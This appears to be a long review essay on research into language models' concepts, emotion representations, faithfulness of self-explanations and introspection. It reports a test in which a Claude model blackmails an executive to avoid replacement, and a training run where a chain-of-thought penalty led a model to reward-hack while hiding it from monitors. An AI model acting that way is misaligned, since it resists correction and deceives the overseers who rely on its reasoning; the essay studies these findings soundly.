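It then gave each possible answer *c* a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is highest when *c* is correct. With *k* = 1, the neighbouring answers score almost as well, and with larger values some distant answers do. The network added the scores for five values of *k*, and only the correct answer scored well on all five. Because it calculated its answers this way, the network isn't a lookup table like Block's.

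But a model that has such a mechanism may not always use it. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix", in which sophisticated mechanisms run alongside memorised text and shallow shortcuts. Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its representation of the board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules are then good enough. Claude's ordinary addition also combines several partial methods. Models tested on syllogisms had a circuit that tracked logical form, but mechanisms that responded to the content could overwhelm it. The models were less likely to accept a valid argument if it began with an absurd premise, such as "All apples are vegetations."

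Merullo and colleagues (2025) separated some of these mechanisms by removing the parts of a model's weights that mattered for only a few inputs. The model became worse at reciting text and answering questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a passage in its prompt.

People also use shortcuts and tend to reject valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people can override their shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain many cases, whereas a model has no central control over its mechanisms. They conclude that we can't tell from a model's success on a test whether it used a principle or many shortcuts, which gives us less reason to trust it. This argument is stronger as a reason for distrusting models than as a reason for denying that they have concepts. Someone who is sometimes misled by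 an absurd premise can still have the concept of a valid argument, but we need to know how often this happens before relying on their judgement.

### Inferring a concept from its description

The features above came from reading text that mostly names things. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (*PNAS*, 2025), Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested how well a model works out a concept from a description. The model saw one or more descriptions paired with words, then a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and had to produce the word. LLaMA3-70B, an openly available model trained only to predict text, gave exactly the right word 79.5% of the time after one example and 89.5% after 24.

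To test whether the model was just copying from the prompt, the researchers included the test description in the prompt with a wrong label, such as a random string. When this was the only example, the model repeated the label. As they added correct examples for other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word instead, so it wasn't just copying. It could still have remembered similar definitions from training. Scrambling the word order made it less accurate, which suggests it wasn't only matching keywords.

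The researchers then compared the model's internal activity for these descriptions with human judgements. The table includes two older kinds of representation. FastText gives each word one fixed list of numbers, while sense vectors give each meaning of a word its own list.

| Comparison with people | LLaMA3-70B | FastText | Sense vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with ratings of how similar two concepts are | 0.776 | 0.464 | 0.513 |
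| Choosing the odd one out of three objects (% agreement) | 52.4 | 43.5 | 49.7 |
| Sorting objects into categories (% correct) | 90.6 | 77.9 | 85.1 |

The odd-one-out figure is less impressive than the others. Guessing would give 33%, and disagreement among people limits the achievable score to about 68%, so the model scored just over halfway between the two. It did worst when people had chosen by colour or texture, which makes sense because they had seen pictures and the model had learned only from text. It did better at placing things on scales, such as animals by speed, with a median correlation of 0.817 with human ratings across 52 scales. The model's activity also helped predict brain activity in people looking at pictures of the objects, especially in areas that process more abstract visual information.

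The relations among the concepts stayed much the same when Xu and colleagues changed the examples in the prompt. This is good evidence that the model's representations are organised somewhat like ours. But the comparisons with people and brains are correlations, and the researchers accept that models may not use these representations when they write ordinary text. The study therefore supports the conditions about responding to the right things much better than the condition that the model relies on the representation.

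### Representing an emotion and having one

Research on emotion concepts has gone further in testing causes. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion. They averaged the model's activity over each set of stories, subtracted the average for all the emotions, and removed patterns common in unemotional text. This left one direction per emotion.

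These directions respond to more than emotion words. In one test, a user happily reported having taken Tylenol and asked for more. The "terrified" direction was more active when the dose was 8,000 mg than when it was 1,000 mg, although only one digit of the message had changed. The difference appeared mainly in the later layers, after the network had combined the number with the rest of the message. The directions are also organized much as psychologists arrange human emotions, from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to intense.

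Steering changed what the model preferred. The researchers asked it to choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity a score, as in chess rankings. Strengthening the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and strengthening "hostile" lowered it by 303. They also placed an earlier version of the model in a fictional company, where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Without steering, it did so in 22% of runs. Steering towards desperation and away from calm raised this to 72%, and steering the other way reduced it to 0%, according to *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026).

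Sofroniew and colleagues tried a range of steering strengths, which is more informative than testing one extreme setting. When they suppressed calm very strongly, the model often told the whole company about the executive's affair instead of attempting blackmail. This is a familiar problem with strong steering, and a tester who looked only at the blackmail rate could have mistaken it for an improvement.

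The researchers say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning that it behaves somewhat like a person who has an emotion, and that representations of emotion concepts drive this behaviour. They stress that this doesn't imply that Claude feels anything. They found no good evidence of a lasting emotional state. These representations follow whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage, and they work in much the same way for the user, the assistant and invented characters.

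Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude represents emotion concepts but deny that it has functional emotions. They argue that fear temporarily reorganises a person's thinking by narrowing attention, speeding up decisions and making the person readier to flee. They don't see this in Claude, whose network performs the same sequence of operations whatever it reads. They also point out that the same human emotion produces varied brain activity on different occasions, so a consistent "fear" direction seems to them more like the meaning of a word than an emotion.

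Goldenberg and Gross's point about consistency is weaker than their argument about reorganisation, because averaging over 1,200 stories would produce a single direction even if the individual cases varied a lot. But a fixed sequence of operations doesn't rule out reorganisation. How much a model draws on each earlier word depends on what the words are, so researchers could test whether activating "afraid" makes it draw more on words about threats. Goldenberg and Gross say they would accept evidence of lasting changes of this kind.

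Claude can have the concept of fear whether or not it has emotions. A calm novelist can work out what a frightened character will do, and a baby can be frightened without having the concept of fear. Evidence about the concept should therefore come from tasks that require it. For example, researchers could suppress the "terrified" direction and check whether Claude still recognises that someone who has taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol is in danger.

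## How the faithfulness of a self-explanation is measured

Suppose Claude tells someone who has taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol to call a doctor and, when asked why, says that the dose was dangerously high. That is a good reason for the advice, but the explanation is faithful only if the size of the dose actually affected what Claude said. If Claude would give the same advice to anyone who mentions taking pills, the explanation is still plausible but not faithful.

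Researchers usually measure plausibility by having people rate a model's explanations or by comparing them with explanations that people wrote. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that the result depends on who is asked. Someone without medical training may be convinced by an explanation full of technical terms that a doctor would see was wrong. They also cite studies in which people found explanations persuasive even though the model's answer was incorrect. An explanation can also be faithful when the answer is wrong. If a model misreads a dose of 8,000 as 800 and says that it gave no warning because the dose was low, the explanation is faithful because it gives the model's actual reason.

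Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trace the current concern to 2023 work on biased prompts, where models read the evidence selectively to reach conclusions that seemed settled in advance. Those models wrote a chain of thought, which is reasoning written out before the answer. Other self-explanations come after the answer. In either case, researchers cannot simply look up what produced the answer, so they test explanations indirectly by changing the question, using the explanation to make predictions, or searching the network for the things it mentions.

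### Changing one factor

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the first method with a question about why a man called Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. A model answers that he wanted to be helpful. The researchers then insert one word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late. If the model now answers that he wanted to take credit, the added word changed the answer, and a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention it.

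For each question, the test records two things:

- I = 1 if the insertion changes the answer, and 0 otherwise;
- M = 1 if the new explanation mentions the insertion, and 0 otherwise.

The score, called Phi-CCT, is the correlation between I and M over the whole set of questions. Suppose a tester tries 100 insertions and gets these results:

| | Explanation mentions it | Explanation doesn't mention it |
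|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | 15 | 5 |
| Answer stays the same | 10 | 70 |

The correlation is then:

(15 × 70 − 10 × 5) / √(25 × 75 × 20 × 80) ≈ 0.58

Some earlier tests used only the top row, where this model would score 75%. A model that copied the whole question into every explanation would score 100% on that measure. It would get no credit under Phi-CCT, because it would mention every insertion, whether or not the insertion mattered.

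The test still depends on what counts as a mention. "Jordan secretly stayed late because he is ambitious" contains the word but doesn't say that it affected the answer. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) excluded hint-based tests from their comparison because the results depend on how researchers decide whether a model has acknowledged the hint. In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) add that a model may base its new answer on another part of the altered text, so its explanation could correctly mention that part and still fail the test.

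An insertion can also influence the model without changing its answer. If inserting "secretly" lowers the model's confidence that Jordan was being helpful from 95% to 55%, the simple version of the test records no influence. No version of the test can detect a factor that the tester didn't think to change.

When a model writes out a chain of thought, researchers can edit that reasoning as well as the question. Sun and colleagues describe tests that cut the reasoning short, replace it with dots or plant a mistake in it, and then measure how far the probability of the original answer falls. A fall from 0.9 to 0.5 gives a score of 0.4. Another test makes the model unlearn the knowledge used in one step at a time, and the score is the fraction of steps for which this changes the answer, so two steps out of five also gives 0.4. These tests measure whether the answer depends on the reasoning, which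 differs slightly from whether the reasoning mentions what influenced the answer. A model could write down everything that influenced its answer even if it would have reached the same answer without writing anything.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

If a model says that it diagnosed heart disease because of a patient's age, a reader should be able to guess what it would say about a similar but younger patient. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) used this idea to test 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had diabetes or an employee would quit, and chose between two actions in moral dilemmas about a car that will hit someone. The researchers paired each case with another from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol,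 which produced 7,000 pairs.

Five other models then tried to predict the first model's answer to the second question. They saw both questions and its answer to the first, and made one prediction without its explanation and one with it. If A₀ is their accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it, the normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is:

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

The NSG is the share of the possible improvement in prediction accuracy that the explanations achieved. For Google's Gemma 3 4B, accuracy rose from 70.37% to 81.19%, a gain of 10.82 points out of a possible 29.63, so the NSG was 36.5%. A score of 100% would mean that every prediction was correct with the explanations, and a negative score means that the explanations lowered accuracy.

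The explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. The table gives some of the results, with the smaller models first in each family.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation (%) | Accuracy with explanation (%) | NSG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 69.3 | 76.7 | 24.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8 | 70.1 | 17.5 |
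| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4 | 81.2 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0 | 79.5 | 26.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.5 | 81.8 | 33.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 |

The gain rises steadily with model size in the Qwen family, but Gemma's levels off at 4 billion parameters, and Claude Opus did worse than the smaller Sonnet. Mayne and colleagues suggest that very weak models explain themselves badly and that size stops mattering much beyond a modest level of ability. Hase and Potts also found that, before special training, larger models' explanations were no more faithful than smaller models'.

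The mean gain varied widely by subject, from 42.8% for the diabetes questions to only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions much worse (−30.4%). In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women. Its explanation cited the equal numbers and a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Explanations misled all five predictors in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model.

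The gain is harder to interpret than its formula suggests. Mayne and colleagues also gave the predictors an explanation that a different model had written for the same answer. In the five families they compared, the gain was 28.0% to 33.2% with the other model's explanation and 30.2% to 35.9% with the model's own. The other model's explanation therefore gave about nine-tenths of the benefit. Perhaps different models use similar criteria, so the borrowed explanations were largely true of the first model too. Or perhaps any sensible explanation of an answer helps a reader guess the model's next answer, in which case much of the gain comes from plausibility.

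The gain also depends on which model reads the explanations. Gemini 3 Flash was already 79.4% accurate without them and improved by 4.8 points, an NSG of about 23%. Qwen3-32B started at 65.0% and improved by 11.9 points, an NSG of 34%. Without explanations, the predictors said far too often that the answer would change, and correcting this error accounted for part of the improvement. For example, when the answer stayed the same, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change in 35.4% of cases without the explanation and 18.2% with it.

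An explanation can also support good predictions and be false as a process report, like Claude's claim that it adds by carrying the one.

### Looking for the named concepts inside the model

Neither kind of test examines the network. NeuroFaith, the method that Bhan and colleagues developed, works in three steps. Another language model first lists the concepts that the explanation presents as important. The researchers then check whether each concept matters in the part of the network that handles the task. If the explanation names *p* concepts, and mᵢ is 1 when concept *i* matters and 0 when it doesn't, the faithfulness of the explanation is:

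F = (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₚ) / p

Suppose a model flags a message as harmful and its explanation mentions a threat, a weapon, a home address and an insult. If the first three matter inside the model and the insult doesn't, the explanation's faithfulness score is 3/4.

Bhan and colleagues' simplest case involves one concept. To name the home country of the director of the film *Persona*, a model can first identify Ingmar Bergman and then recall that he was Swedish. If its explanation says that Bergman directed the film, the researchers look for Bergman in the model's internal activity that leads to the answer. They use Patchscopes, a technique in which a language model describes a piece of internal activity in words. The explanation counts as faithful if Bergman appears in at least one of these descriptions. In another example, the model answered correctly and its explanation named the linguist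 Morris Halle, but the activity pointed to Noam Chomsky.

The largest model tested, Gemma 2 27B, answered 22.3% of such questions correctly. When it did, its explanation named the right intermediate person or thing 77.8% of the time, but the one it named showed up inside the model only 68.8% of the time. For the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, the one named showed up inside the model 48.4% of the time.

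Some of the failures may reflect unfaithful explanations. A model trained on many texts that mention *Persona* and "Sweden" together could answer without representing Bergman, then mention him because he makes the answer seem reasonable. But Patchscopes might also fail to describe a concept that is there. When it does find a concept, the model may still not use it, as with any probe. A second version of the test, also from Bhan and colleagues, alters the activity related to a concept and measures the effect on the answer, which gives better evidence that the concept affects the answer.

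Both versions check only what the explanation includes. An explanation that names one real influence and omits five others gets full marks.

### Why the tests disagree

Suppose a message contains a threat and is written in a regional dialect, and both make a model more likely to flag it, but the model's explanation mentions only the threat. One tester rewrites the message in standard English and the verdict changes, so the explanation fails the test because it omitted dialect. Another tester keeps the dialect and varies the threat, and the explanation does well because it helps predict the verdicts. NeuroFaith finds that *threat* matters inside the model and gives the explanation a score of 1. All three results are correct, since the explanation names one real influence and omits another, and only the first tester looked for the omitted one.

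Sun and colleagues trained three fairly small models to do better on one such test and then checked whether they also improved on others. Training on one way of editing the reasoning improved the score on a different way of editing it in 96 of 144 comparisons, which is only somewhat more than the half we would expect if the tests had nothing in common. Training on the unlearning test improved the other scores more often, in 47 of 55 comparisons. But the researchers note that this test covers only knowledge that the model has put into words, so it wouldn't detect the dialect either.

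They conclude that faithfulness isn't a single quantity. It seems that an explanation could be right or wrong about many things, and that each test checks a few of them. In the ConceptARC check, for instance, models' stated rules nearly always fitted the grids the models produced, which is one of the easier things to get right.

### Whether the tests suit language models

Herrewijnen and colleagues make a more basic complaint. They argue that existing measures of faithfulness aren't suitable for self-explanations, because most of them alter the input and rely on assumptions that language models violate. They take three such assumptions from a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg:

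1. Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. But a single language model can give different answers, and different explanations, when it runs twice on the same prompt.
2. A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. But removing a comma can change a language model's answer.
3. Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. But a language model may ignore the input. Some go on labelling a review as positive or negative after researchers have deleted every word that expresses a feeling.

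The second point is a serious problem for the test with Jordan. If "secretly" changes 20% of a model's answers and an extra space changes 18%, most of the changes probably have little to do with the word's meaning, and we shouldn't expect an explanation to mention the word. A tester can measure this effect by making edits that don't change the meaning. The third point is weaker. If a model says that it relied on the word "delightful" but gives the same answer without it, that is some evidence that the explanation is unfaithful, as Herrewijnen and colleagues accept.

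The best reply comes from prediction tests, which the critics set aside in a footnote. Mayne and colleagues compared real cases instead of deleting or inserting words. These cases often differed in two features at once, so the test didn't need to assume that features contribute independently. Three wordings of the prompt gave Qwen3-32B similar gains, between 26.3% and 29.9%. To allow for randomness, Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly and calculated how well a predictor could do if it always knew the model's most likely answer. The highest possible gain was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, but the actual gains were about 35% for both. Randomness therefore explains less than half of the shortfall.

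This answers the objection for short questions that have two possible answers and are built mostly from rows of a table. It doesn't show that anyone can measure the faithfulness of a long explanation of why a model wrote a poem as it did. Herrewijnen and colleagues would prefer to judge explanations partly by whether they help people make decisions. But they say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so people would still need to measure faithfulness under their proposal.

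### Training for faithful explanations

Researchers can also train a model to improve its faithfulness score. Cheah and colleagues rewarded two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, whenever an explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or left out one that hadn't. The correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and reached 0.691 on questions that weren't used in training.

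The improvement didn't extend far beyond the kind of insertion used in training. After training on random words, Llama mentioned a user's opinion slightly more appropriately, but Qwen didn't. Training on user opinions didn't improve how either model reported random words. So the models seem to have learned to report one kind of influence more than influences in general.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models only to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion would change their answer. The models became quite good at this, with a correlation above 0.66, but still struggled to mention the same insertions when they explained their decisions. An unfaithful explanation therefore doesn't show that a model has no information about what influenced it. (Training models to report their internal activity, as Li and colleagues did, is a more direct approach.)

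Hase and Potts added cues to questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. A second model read the first model's reasoning and predicted what the first would have answered without the cue. Training rewarded reasoning that made this prediction correct, so the reasoning had to report the cue's influence when, and only when, the cue had influenced the answer. Training did not require the model to stop following the cue. For many of the training examples, the model rewrote its own reasoning to state explicitly that the cue had influenced its answer.

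They scored the results by combining the share of swayed answers that the second model caught with the share of unswayed answers that it cleared:

score = √(share caught × share cleared)

A reader who correctly identified 90% of the cases where the cue swayed the model and 40% of the cases where it didn't would score √(0.9 × 0.4), or 60%. A reader who always suspected the cue would score zero. Training raised the score by 35 points for gpt-oss-120b, a fairly large OpenAI model. On more varied altered questions, which had no planted cue, training improved the accuracy of predictions by only 2 points. It also did not help with cues against an answer, which is surprising if the model had learned to notice what was swaying it. The 2-point gain is probably a better guide than the 35-point gain to how much more faithful the model's explanations became overall.

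### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers also read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour, and Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) calls them a boon for safety researchers. One such misbehaviour is reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut to a high score in training without doing the task as intended. Developers might be tempted to penalise a model for writing about such shortcuts.

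Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty of this kind reached a model's reasoning by accident. The run wasn't part of any released model. Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

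If the 26% reflects the number of shortcuts, there were about 1,260 at the end of the run for every 1,000 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen roughly fourfold, from 112 to about 459. Someone who only counted suspicious words would have concluded that the model was behaving better.

In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the model wrote about hacking at a roughly constant rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although it comes from one small run and one comparison. Cheah and colleagues' reward also acts on what a model writes, but it penalises the model for leaving out a real influence, whereas Google accidentally penalised it for admitting one.

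## Whether models can report on the concepts inside them

A model can give a faithful explanation without any access to its own workings. If it says it flagged a message because of a threat, it may have inferred the right reason just from the message and the fact that people usually flag threats, as any other reader could. A report is introspective only if it comes from the state it describes.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for a model's report on its own state to count as introspection, including that the report is accurate. A second condition is that the report depends on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A model that correctly says it is a transformer may have learned the sentence in training, in which case its report doesn't depend on its architecture in this way. A third is that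 this dependence runs inside the model rather than through the text it has written. A model that notices it keeps mentioning the sea, and infers that something is making it do so, is using evidence available to anyone who reads the text.

Lindsey's remaining condition is that the model recognises something about its state before putting it into words. Suppose researchers stimulate a model's representation of love while asking what it is thinking about. The question leads the model to begin with "I am thinking about", and the stimulation then makes "love" the most likely next word. The resulting sentence is true, but it fails the condition because the model recognised nothing about its state before finishing the sentence.

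A common test is whether a model describes itself better than an equally informed outsider does. Philosophers call this advantage privileged access, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates it with hunger, which other people can only infer from your face, your words or physical measurements. Models seem to lack privileged access to their temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choices are. A model can estimate its temperature, but another model that sees the same prompt and text does just as well.

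In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found a similar problem in experiments where models predicted labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words did at least as well as the models. When the researchers chose labels that didn't follow the meaning of the text, a model's accuracy fell to nearly what it would get by always giving the most common label.

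But an outsider's success doesn't rule out introspection. Someone whose stomach is rumbling loudly can feel that they are hungry, even if everyone else in the room can tell too. A model's failure to beat an outsider is therefore weaker evidence against introspection than its success would be for it.

### Concept injection

Researchers can set a particular representation in a model and then ask the model about it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that nobody can do this with a person. For each of 50 words, such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activity just before it answered a prompt like "Tell me about bread." Subtracting the average activity for other words gave a direction for that word. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, added the direction to its activity, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and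 what the thought was about.

A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, reported a thought before mentioning the word, and identified the concept. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. None of the released Claude models that Lindsey tested reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. A true false-alarm rate of 3% could plausibly produce that result, but it would still be far below 20%.

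The model failed in most trials. Sometimes it denied detecting anything, but the concept still appeared in its answer, as when it added that the ocean remained calm. When the injection was too strong, the concept dominated the answer, and the model might claim to see a speck of dust. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, with no explanation of the experiment, it gave promising answers in 2 of 50 trials.

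Lindsey tested two less interesting explanations. The first was that injection might make a model say yes to everything, but it didn't increase yes answers to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The second was that injecting "bread" might just make a model more likely to talk about bread, and saying yes gave it a way to do so. Lindsey therefore changed the prompt so that a model that detected nothing could also talk about any concept. Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of trials.

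In an experiment closer to something a model might do in ordinary use, Lindsey made Opus 4.1 answer a question with the irrelevant word "bread" and then asked whether it had meant to. The model answered that the word was an accident, but when Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into its earlier internal activity, it answered that the word was intended. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the model must have used information from that earlier activity.

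### Noticing a concept without knowing which

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two large, openly available models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of its usable answers but named the right concept in only 1.3% to 13.9%. Llama's highest rates were 31.7% for reporting an injection and 12.9% for naming the right concept. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

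When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partial access to what was injected, we would expect near misses, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual and then guess what it is. In support of this, stopping the injection before Qwen began to answer hardly changed how often Qwen reported a thought, but at many layers it made Qwen much less likely to mention the right concept.

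Their controls also show that a tendency to say yes could explain a good part of the effect, though not all of it. In one of the better settings, injection led Qwen to say in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. Qwen detected injected thoughts more often than that.

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found more sensitivity to content. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model it tested almost always denied that a concept had been injected, even though the model's middle layers carried a signal of the injection. After reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model reported 39.9% of injections instead of 0.3%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Its answers about which of nine concepts had been injected then carried 1.05 bits of information, up from 0.61. If the concepts were equally common, perfect answers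 would carry log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, so the model's answers carried about a third of the maximum.

Lederman and Mahowald object that injecting a concept makes its word more likely whether or not the model recognises anything. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) provides an example of this problem. The evaluators wrote the start of the answer, including the claim to have detected a thought, and the model only had to name the concept. Mamba-3 correctly named 49 of 101 concepts and Nemotron 93 of 99. These are good scores for naming a concept, but they don't show that either model would have noticed the injection.

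### How models detect an injection

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, detects an injected concept. Features they call gates push the model to answer "No". An injection weakly activates a very large number of other features, which together suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the gates to their normal levels during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. With the gates reset, the model could still often name the concept if the researchers wrote the "Yes" for it (46.2%, down from 57.7%), so detecting and naming a concept seem to rely on largely different parts of the network.

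The mechanism is more complicated than a single direction that means "yes". If there were only one such direction, injecting the opposite of a vector that produced a "yes" should push the model towards "no". But for 23.3% of the pairs of easily detected concepts, the model detected the injection both when the researchers injected the difference between the two concepts and when they injected its reverse.

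Singh and colleagues argue that even a reliable detector needn't involve introspection in a strong sense. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activity was unusually large. The rule's output would depend on the internal state, but the rule wouldn't represent that state *as* a state of the system. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) takes a more favourable view because it finds that models process information about their internal state and regulate whether to express it before they answer. That is more than a simple threshold does, but additional stages of processing alone wouldn't amount to introspection in the strong sense.

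Singh and colleagues also added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had both reproduced Lindsey's basic result, but they often reported an injection in these trials. When the researchers added an option to answer that the prompt had manipulated the model, Llama performed close to chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

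This is good evidence that the models weren't detecting tampering in particular, but weaker evidence that they detected nothing about themselves. Someone can notice a tune in their head without knowing whether they heard it in a shop or remembered it. Singh and colleagues accept that a real inner monitor could also fail to identify where a state came from. Lederman and Mahowald's result seems more damaging to the idea that models report their *concepts*, since the models they tested often detected something without identifying what it was.

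### Training models to describe their internals

In the injection experiments, most models hadn't practised reporting. Li and colleagues instead trained models on tens of thousands of correct descriptions of a target model, and compared the target as its own explainer with other models. They used three tasks:

- **Describing a feature.** The explainer receives a direction from the target's activity as if it were a word, and says what kind of text activates it. For a direction active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names".
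- **Predicting the effect of changing activity.** The target reads "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers replace some of its activity with activity from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer says whether the target's answer changes, and to what.
- **Predicting the effect of removing text.** The target answers a multiple-choice question that includes a hint such as "Hint: B". The explainer says what the target would answer without the hint.

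The table gives results for describing Llama-3.1-8B. The middle column shows how closely descriptions of new features matched the existing descriptions, as rated by another model. The last column covers a task the explainers weren't trained on, which was to describe the target's whole activity at one point in a text. It shows how well those descriptions predicted where similar activity would occur. Both scores are out of 100.

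| Explainer | New features | Whole activity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, best version | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Copying the description of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The main target for the other two tasks was Qwen3-8B. After training, Qwen described the effect of changed activity exactly right 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. For removed hints, Qwen scored 83.4% and Llama 58.1%. Without training, Qwen scored only 5.0% on changed activity and 8.9% on removed hints.

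Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own internals. The comparison with Qwen and the much larger Llama supports this, but Llama-3-8B explained the target as well as the target did. The researchers think that an explainer does well when its activity resembles the target's. The target therefore apparently has no advantage over closely related models.

The tasks also differ from ordinary introspection. In the feature task, the researchers give the model a piece of activity to interpret, so it doesn't have to notice that it is in that state. In the hint task, Qwen might simply work out how it would answer without the hint, which would give it an advantage over Llama even if it represented nothing about its own reasoning. The researchers also trained a copy and left the target unchanged, so strictly speaking, each "self-explainer" describes the model it was before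 training.

### Judgements about grammar

Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, made close relatives the main comparison. They tested 21 openly available models, without extra training, on pairs of sentences like "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". For a pair S₁ and S₂, a model's own preference is:

Direct = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

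The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better, in several wordings, and used the probabilities of its possible answers to calculate a second preference, Meta. If model A can introspect, its Meta scores should follow its own Direct scores more closely than those of a very similar model B:

correlation(Meta_A, Direct_A) > correlation(Meta_A, Direct_B)

Some of the models were identical except for the random numbers that started their training, so B could be very similar indeed.

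The models did well on grammar by both measures. But on the 294 pairs where the models disagreed enough for a useful test, the correlation between Meta and Direct never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. Once the researchers allowed for how similar two models were, a model's answers didn't match its own probabilities any better than they matched another model's. The result was the same when models chose between possible next words, including in nonsense sentences with no right answer.

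This is a stricter test of self-access than Li and colleagues' comparison with Qwen, but a positive result is hard to get when A and B are nearly the same. The question may also not require introspection. Whether "every child have studied" is good English is a question about English, and a model can answer it from what it has read about grammar without examining its own habits. The study therefore supports the claim that models judge and produce sentences in partly different ways more strongly than the claim that they couldn't report their habits if asked directly.

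Models may have information about themselves that they don't use until they are trained to. Li and colleagues' results are compatible with this. Before such training, their Qwen model predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing a hint would change its answer, although the answer changed in about half of them.

### Using a concept and thinking of oneself as using it

A model that sorts reviews into positive and negative uses the concept of a positive review. Singh and colleagues point out that nobody thinks this shows that the model introspects on its representation of positive reviews, even though the sorting depends on its internal activity. To report "I am classifying this review as positive", the model also needs some concept of itself and of classifying. Similarly, a child can sort red blocks from blue ones before they can think about how they do it.

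Similarly, a model that outputs "bread" after an injection may only be using the concept of bread. "I notice a thought about bread" also makes a claim about the model itself. There is limited evidence that detecting an injected concept and naming it go together, since models often detect an injection without identifying the concept, and can name the concept when someone else writes the "Yes" that reports the injection.

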